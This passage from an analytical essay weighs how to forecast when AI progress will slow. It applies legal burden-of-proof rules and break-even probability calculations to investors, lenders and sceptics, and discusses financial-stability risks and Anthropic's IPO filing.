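Alexander himself says that the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand the process behind it, and he uses the default assumption only when we know nothing about that process. He and his critics therefore disagree mostly about how much anyone knows. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the statistical method behind METR's chart never uses the models' release dates. The exponential growth is therefore a real pattern in the results, not a product of the method. But the chart includes no theory of why AI improves, so it gives no reason to expect the growth to continue.

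We know most about revenue and computing power. Customers' budgets, chip factories and the size of the world economy all limit their growth, and these limits provide the identifiable time scales that Caves says should take precedence over Gott's formula. Anyone forecasting AI progress over five years or more should model these inputs directly, because past growth in capability has always come with growth in them.

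We know much less about new ideas, so it is hard to avoid relying on something like the default. Nobody has a good theory of how often a change as large as reasoning comes along, or of how far the present methods can go before another is needed. For those methods, we should apply the default from 2024, which gives them only about an even chance of continuing unchanged for as long as they have already lasted.

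A causal model should still not be trusted over the trend until it has predicted new results better than the trend did. The energy forecasters had detailed models of the power industry, but for years they would have made better forecasts by extending a trend line. Ge and colleagues had a sensible causal story about base models and reasoning, but it led them to predict the slowdown too early. A model's developers can show that it beats the trend only if they publish their forecasts in advance.

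The trend is probably good enough for forecasting the next year, provided the forecaster allows for a wide range of doubling times. It is much less useful for predicting when the trend will end. Under Lindy's law, the longer a trend has lasted, the longer it is expected to continue, so someone who applies the law every day will make their longest prediction on the day the trend breaks. A company that wants any warning has to watch the factors that could cause the break, such as lenders' willingness to finance new data centres and the gains developers get from each larger training run.

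## Who has to prove what when money depends on the answer

The evidence so far can't show when AI progress will slow, so investors and sceptics often argue about which of them has to prove their case. An investor may say that people should accept a trend this strong until someone shows why it will end. A sceptic may reply that anyone who asks for trillions of dollars should first show that progress will continue. Lawyers and philosophers have rules for deciding who bears the burden of proof, but these rules conflict when applied to AI.

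### How law and argument assign the burden

The simplest rule is that whoever asserts something must prove it. A builder who sues a customer over an unpaid bill has to show that the customer owes the money. The customer can win by saying nothing if the builder's evidence is poor. Without this rule, people could make any number of accusations without evidence and leave others to disprove them.

Another rule puts the burden on whoever rejects a presumption, which is a claim that people accept until someone gives good reason not to. Macagno (2010), examining the philosopher Douglas Walton's theory of presumption, cites section 667 of California's Evidence Code, under which a person is presumed dead if nobody has heard from them in five years. The family doesn't have to find a body, and an insurer that believes the person is alive has to produce some evidence. Presumptions like this let people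 reach a conclusion with incomplete information.

Under a third rule, the strength of evidence required depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so a jury should convict only if the chance of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. In most civil cases, a mistake in either direction does about the same harm, so the claim only has to be more likely true than false.

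Courts also separate the duty to prove the whole case, which stays with one party, from the duty to answer the latest evidence, which can pass back and forth. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) argues that legal ideas about burdens can also help analyse ordinary arguments. In the AI dispute, sceptics had to answer METR's time horizons, and defenders then had to answer Naam's data from inside companies, but neither changed who has to make the case for a loan.

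The psychologists Hahn and Oaksford (2007) point out in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation* that law and discussion usually have different goals. A court has to make a practical decision, so it needs a threshold such as reasonable doubt. People in a discussion often want only to adjust how strongly they believe a claim, so it may not matter whether their belief passes any threshold. Two analysts who put the chance that AI progress stalls by 2030 at 20% and 35% can compare their reasons without either having a burden of proof. They need a threshold only when one of them has to decide whether to buy a bond.

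### What the rules require of investors and sceptics

An investor who says that progress will continue and a sceptic who predicts a stall are both making claims, so under the first rule both have to supply evidence. A sceptic who says only "you haven't convinced me" has made no claim about AI and doesn't have to prove anything.

The second rule depends on which presumption people start from. Scott Alexander presumes in Astral Codex Ten that the trend will continue, so he puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI will never reach some particular alarming level. A bank instead treats a business plan as unproven until the borrower supports it. Richard Whately, an English theologian, argued in the 1820s for a presumption in favour of existing institutions, but applied to AI investment it could support either side, because AI has been improving for years and the money is still unspent.

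| Rule | Investor who says progress will continue | Sceptic who predicts a stall | Sceptic who withholds assent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever asserts must prove | Must prove it | Must prove it | Owes nothing |
| Whoever rejects a presumption must prove, if trends presumably continue | Owes nothing at first | Must prove it | Must say why the presumption fails |
| The same rule, if business plans are presumably unproven | Must prove it | Owes nothing at first | Owes nothing |
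| The cost of error sets the standard | Depends on what the investor could gain or lose | Depends on what the sceptic does about it | Depends on what the sceptic does about it |

The last row matters most for anyone who manages money, because they have to act even when they are undecided. A pension manager who is undecided about AI still has to either hold AI shares or leave them out. If the fund follows a stock index, it already owns them, so an undecided manager who does nothing is betting on AI.

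Defenders of current methods also say that nobody has shown a mechanism that would cause a stall soon. How much this proves depends on how likely experts would be to find such a mechanism if it existed. Suppose the chance of a stall is 30% before anyone looks, and that experts would spot 40% of coming stalls in advance but would raise a convincing false alarm 10% of the time when no stall was coming. If they find nothing, the chance of a stall falls only to 22%. If they would spot 90% of coming stalls, it falls to about 5%. A failed search is weak evidence against the problem Bengio worries about, which is a difficulty that nobody foresees.

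*A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010) makes legal standards precise enough for a computer to apply. It builds on a model by Thomas Gordon, Henry Prakken and Walton in which people give each argument a weight. To meet the ordinary civil standard, the best argument for a claim only has to outweigh the best argument against it. To meet the criminal standard, it has to outweigh it by a clear margin, and the opposing argument must also be weak in itself. The claim that capabilities will keep rising for another year probably meets the civil standard. The claim that current methods will keep producing progress for five years doesn't come close to meeting the criminal standard, because there are strong objections, such as that compute can't keep growing at its old rate and that reasoning models have existed for only about two years.

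### How likely does progress have to be?

For a single investment, the third rule becomes a short calculation. An investor who cares only about the average outcome should go ahead if the chance that progress continues is above

*p* = *L*/(*G* + *L*)

- ***G*** is what the investor gains if progress continues.
- ***L*** is what the investor loses if it stalls.

Suppose a shareholder pays 100 for a stake that will be worth 250 if progress continues and 40 if it stalls. The gain is 150 and the loss is 60, so the shareholder breaks even if the chance of continued progress is 60/210, or 29%. A lender also puts in 100, but gets back 110 if progress continues and 60 if it stalls. The lender gains 10 or loses 40, so the chance of continued progress must be 40/50, or 80%, for the lender to break even.

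Suppose both read the same evidence and put the chance at 60%. The shareholder can expect 166 on average and should buy, while the lender can expect 90 and should refuse. They reach opposite decisions even though they agree about AI, so neither decision shows who is right about the technology.

| Illustrative investor | Pays | Receives if progress continues | Receives if progress stalls | Break-even chance |
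|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | 100 | 250 | 40 | 29% |
| Lender | 100 | 110 | 60 | 80% |
| Lender with better collateral | 100 | 110 | 90 | 50% |

The table's last row shows that security can replace evidence. If the borrower pledges assets that would raise the lender's recovery in a stall from 60 to 90, the lender can accept much weaker evidence of progress. A lender to a company as rich as Microsoft may need almost none, because Microsoft could repay the loan from its other businesses.

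A sceptic who bets against the same shares gains 60 in a stall and loses 150 otherwise, so the chance of a stall has to be above 71% for the bet to make money on average. If the chance is between 29% and 71%, the sceptic should not bet on a stall, and should buy the shares if only average returns matter.

Most people care about more than average returns, though. Losing 60% of their savings would hurt them more than gaining the same amount would help. If equal proportional changes matter equally, multiplying savings by 2.5 is as good as multiplying them by 0.4 is bad. A person who put all their savings into these shares would then need a 50% chance of continued progress, while someone who put in a fifth would need about 33%.

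The payoffs also have to refer to a particular period and claim. A lender whose loan ends in 2029 needs the borrower to stay solvent until then, whatever happens to AI afterwards. A shareholder may need profits well into the 2030s. Evidence that the trend will probably hold for another year could help the lender a lot and the shareholder very little, which partly offsets the lender's higher threshold.

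### Does the burden reverse for dangerous AI?

Some people who worry about advanced AI say that the burden of proof reverses when the decision is whether to prepare for AI's dangers rather than whether to invest in it. Investors lose money if capabilities stop rising, so someone who recommends AI shares should show that the trend will continue. But if AI could become dangerous, continued progress would cause the catastrophe, so people who oppose preparing for it should show that the trend will stop. On this view, a cautious person can refuse to buy AI shares and still worry about where AI is heading without being inconsistent.

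The argument is right that one forecast can support both attitudes. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that progress continues long enough to matter. That is too low for the shareholder above, who needs 29%. But a precaution that costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 100 is worthwhile at any chance above 1%.

However, the person has compared one probability with two thresholds, so the burden of proof hasn't really reversed. The investor's threshold isn't always high, either. With these payoffs, a shareholder doesn't even have to show that the trend will probably continue.

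The 1% threshold also assumes that continued progress always leads to disaster and that the precaution always works. If continued progress had only a one in ten chance of leading to disaster, and the precaution prevented half of the harm, its expected benefit would fall from 100 to 5 and the threshold would rise from 1% to 20%. If the precaution also cost 5 instead of 1, it would be worthwhile only if progress were certain to continue. Assuming that the harm would be thousands of times the cost gives a much lower threshold, but people who assume this need evidence for the size of the harm and for the precaution's effectiveness. The argument is therefore much stronger for a cheap step, such as testing models before release, than for a long halt to AI development.

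The case for buying AI shares depends partly on how AI progress would affect the investor's other income. A translator who expects to lose work if AI keeps improving might buy the shares as insurance, since they would pay out if that happened.

### An unlikely stall could still cause a crash

Bengio told Milmo that a stall in AI progress is "a minority scenario", but he warns that one could cause a financial crash. These views are consistent because his warning rests on both the probability of a stall and the size of the loss. A critic can fairly ask him why the crash would be so large, but he doesn't have to prove that a stall will happen.

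At the start of 2026, seven technology companies made up more than a third of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. If their shares halved and nothing else changed, the index would fall by about 17%. If the chance of such a fall is 15%, the expected loss is only about 2.5%. An investor with decades to wait could accept that, but someone about to retire might not be able to wait for a recovery. The seven include Apple and Tesla, so their share prices don't depend entirely on AI, but if they fell, other companies' shares would probably fall too.

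The crash could also spread through debt. Morgan Stanley forecast $2.9 trillion of data centre spending, and cash from the large technology companies would cover only about half of it. For much of the rest, developers and their suppliers have turned to corporate bonds, private loans and securities backed by data centre rent. Bader thinks a failure to reach AGI on time could cause trouble in several of these markets at once.

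The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) explains why central bankers share this concern. AI financing has expanded very quickly and is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes stress in one market more likely to spread to others. The financing is circular when, for example, Nvidia invests in OpenAI and OpenAI buys Nvidia's chips. If OpenAI's customers stopped spending, both companies would suffer, and so would anyone who had treated them as separate risks.

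The Bank of England expects AI-related bond sales by the largest cloud companies to more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). It puts the potential exposure of six companies at just over $4 trillion (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026). That figure combines existing debt with leases, orders and guarantees, and most of it would not become a loss even if AI progress stalled.

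The Bank did not forecast a stall in AI progress, and it reported that the British financial system had been resilient and that trouble had so far spread little between markets. But a crash could happen even if models kept improving. According to Hedgeweek, the Bank said in July that AI investment depends on profitable use of the technology, new infrastructure and continued access to finance. If investors lost confidence in any of these, share prices could fall sharply, and investors who had borrowed or followed the same trades would make the fall worse.

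Borrowing can also lead owners to take risks that they would refuse with their own money. The earlier project costs 100 and returns 250 if progress continues or 40 if it stalls. Suppose its owners put in 20 and borrow 80 at 10% interest. If progress continues, they repay 88 and keep 162. If it stalls, the lenders take the 40 and the owners lose only their 20. The owners therefore break even at a 12% chance of continued progress, although the project as a whole needs 29%. At a 20% chance, the project loses 18 on average but the owners still gain about 12. Lenders who understood the project would refuse the loan or charge much more interest. Opaque financing is dangerous because it makes lenders more likely to make such a loan by mistake.

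### People who did not choose the risk

Unlike lenders, many of the people who would lose money in a crash never decided to invest in AI. Workers with pensions in index funds, for example, own whatever companies the indices include. New rules let those indices add very large newly listed companies. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) expected investors to see how the rules worked with SpaceX before Anthropic and OpenAI went public.

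Some people could pay for AI investment even if it succeeds. The Bank of England thinks AI companies' demand for capital may be pushing up interest rates worldwide, which could make mortgages more expensive. But AI investment has also supported economic growth, and people who haven't invested would gain a lot if better models made medicine or education cheaper.

The break-even formula can include these people. Suppose the shareholder's investment would also cost outsiders 40 if progress stalled. The total loss rises from 60 to 100, and the chance of continued progress must exceed 100/250, or 40%, for the investment to be worthwhile for everyone together. If outsiders would also gain 50 from continued progress, the threshold falls to 100/300, or 33%. Both figures are higher than the shareholder's 29%, so evidence that justifies the purchase for the shareholder might not justify it for society.

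Even then, adding gains and losses treats them as interchangeable. A shareholder who loses 60 had a chance of gaining 150, while a worker who loses a job in the same crash may have had no chance of a gain. So it is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence when people other than the investors bear the loss, or to make investors keep enough capital to cover more of their own losses.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, makes a related complaint about disclosure. Companies began issuing modern prospectuses after the railway manias, to describe new shares and their risks to the people buying them. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second statement about the risks to everyone else. He is concerned with harm from AI products, such as workers losing skills because they rely on a model, so his statement wouldn't necessarily cover a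 financial crash. But a crash could also hurt people the prospectus isn't written for, such as pension savers when a lender collapses.

### What Anthropic has told investors

In its October 2026 filing, Anthropic says it believes AI will rapidly transform every sector of the world economy, with greater effects than electricity or the internet, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The filing also includes many warnings, including that buying the company's shares involves "a high degree of risk".

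Several of the warnings would matter in a slowdown. Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Its customers can cut their use fairly quickly, but some of its computing agreements require fixed minimum payments. Missing certain payments could put the company in default on other agreements, bring forward its debt repayments and threaten its access to computing. Anthropic has underestimated its computing needs before, and it warns that overestimating them could leave it paying for equipment it barely uses.

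A company that depends on having the best models is at risk even if progress never slows, because a rival could get ahead. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, reports that over 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. That should worry a lender, but it is better evidence about the risk of falling behind than about the risk of a general stall. Customers usually move to a new model when one appears. If no developer had anything newer to offer, many customers would presumably keep paying for the old one, though competition might force Anthropic to charge less. According to Azhar, the filing doesn't show whether the company can grow fast enough to pay for the computing it has ordered.

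Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as having AI improve AI, and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If he is right, its shareholders are relying on AI to take over much of AI research and on Anthropic to manage this at least as well as its competitors, which assumes more than a continuing trend. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* reports that Anthropic conceded, in a paper about the speed of AI progress, that unknown bottlenecks could slow that progress.

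American law requires a company to tell buyers honestly about serious risks, but not to prove that the business will succeed. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", so buyers have to judge for themselves whether the evidence is strong enough.

A company's warnings to investors carry more weight than an interview would. The State of AI notes that they are legal statements about what managers believe could go wrong, and that the company can be sued if they mislead buyers. But warnings also protect the company from disappointed shareholders, so its lawyers have good reason to include almost everything. Anthropic, for example, lists the risk that people will use its past statements about AI risks against it in court. A warning is therefore weak evidence that the event is likely,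 and a specific fact, such as a minimum payment, is much more informative.

### Do share prices already answer the question?

People who trust markets can reply that all this argument is unnecessary. Thousands of investors have studied AI with their own money at stake, and share prices combine what they know. A sceptic who thinks prices are too high should explain what those investors have missed.

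This is a good reply to someone who wants to bet against AI shares, but nobody can tell from the price alone how likely investors think progress is. In the earlier example, buyers who care only about average returns would pay 100 for the shares even if they thought the chance of continued progress was only 29%. So the price can be high even if most investors expect a stall.

In June, for example, Rolfes (2026) asked in *Anthropic* what the company's prospectus would have to show to justify a $965 billion valuation. The chance of continued progress implied by that valuation depends on what Anthropic would be worth if progress continued and what it would be worth if progress stopped, and nobody knows either number.

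| Assumed value if progress continues | Assumed value if progress stalls | Chance implied by a $965 billion price |
|---|---|---|
| $2.5 trillion | $0.4 trillion | 27% |
| $1.5 trillion | $0.4 trillion | 51% |
| $1.5 trillion | $0.8 trillion | 24% |

The price also reflects Anthropic's competition and costs, and the interest rate, so it is mainly evidence about Repayment. An investor could be sure that models will keep improving and still value the company at very little, because rivals might force it to cut its prices.

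Prices have also been too unstable to be strong evidence. The Bank of England reported that investors' expectations of AI companies' earnings swung repeatedly between July and November. Some of those changes followed real news, but at least some of the valuations must have been far from correct. Sceptics can also find it hard to correct a price that is too high. Someone who bets against a share may run out of money if the price doubles before it falls, and many cautious investors stay away, which leaves the most optimistic buyers to set the price.

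A sceptic who declines to buy shares doesn't need to show that the market is wrong. A high share price is especially poor reassurance for a lender, because the shares may be valuable mainly for a possible large gain that would go to shareholders.

### Do company leaders know best?

Company leaders have seen unreleased models and the results of failed experiments, so they probably know more than any outsider about the next year of progress. They have also committed their companies' money. But they need investors to keep funding them, and most leaders would praise their companies' prospects in almost any circumstances.

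Such a statement is weak evidence if the leader would probably make it either way. Suppose a leader would predict continued progress 95% of the time when it was coming and 80% of the time when it wasn't. An investor who thought continued progress was 60% likely should raise that estimate only to 64% after hearing the prediction. That is still below the lender's 80% threshold, and the shareholder already had enough evidence without the prediction.

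Sceptics can have a financial interest too. LeCun and Sutskever have both raised large sums to pursue their own approaches. That doesn't make them wrong, but investors should discount their confidence for the same reason they discount Amodei's or Altman's.

Statements that go against a leader's interest deserve more weight. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the boom had "elements of irrationality" and that no company would be immune if it collapsed. Altman called many parts of AI "kind of bubbly", and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called it a kind of industrial bubble. All three expected the technology to keep improving but were less confident that investors would get their money back. An investor who trusts their knowledge of AI should take both opinions seriously.

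The leaders' better information is also a reason to ask more of them. Courts sometimes put the burden of proof on a party that alone has access to the facts, since the other side can't reasonably produce them. Anthropic may have had sound business reasons for its redactions to METR's assessment, but the redactions leave a lender with less information. The lender can ask for better collateral, a higher interest rate or a private look at the evidence before signing.
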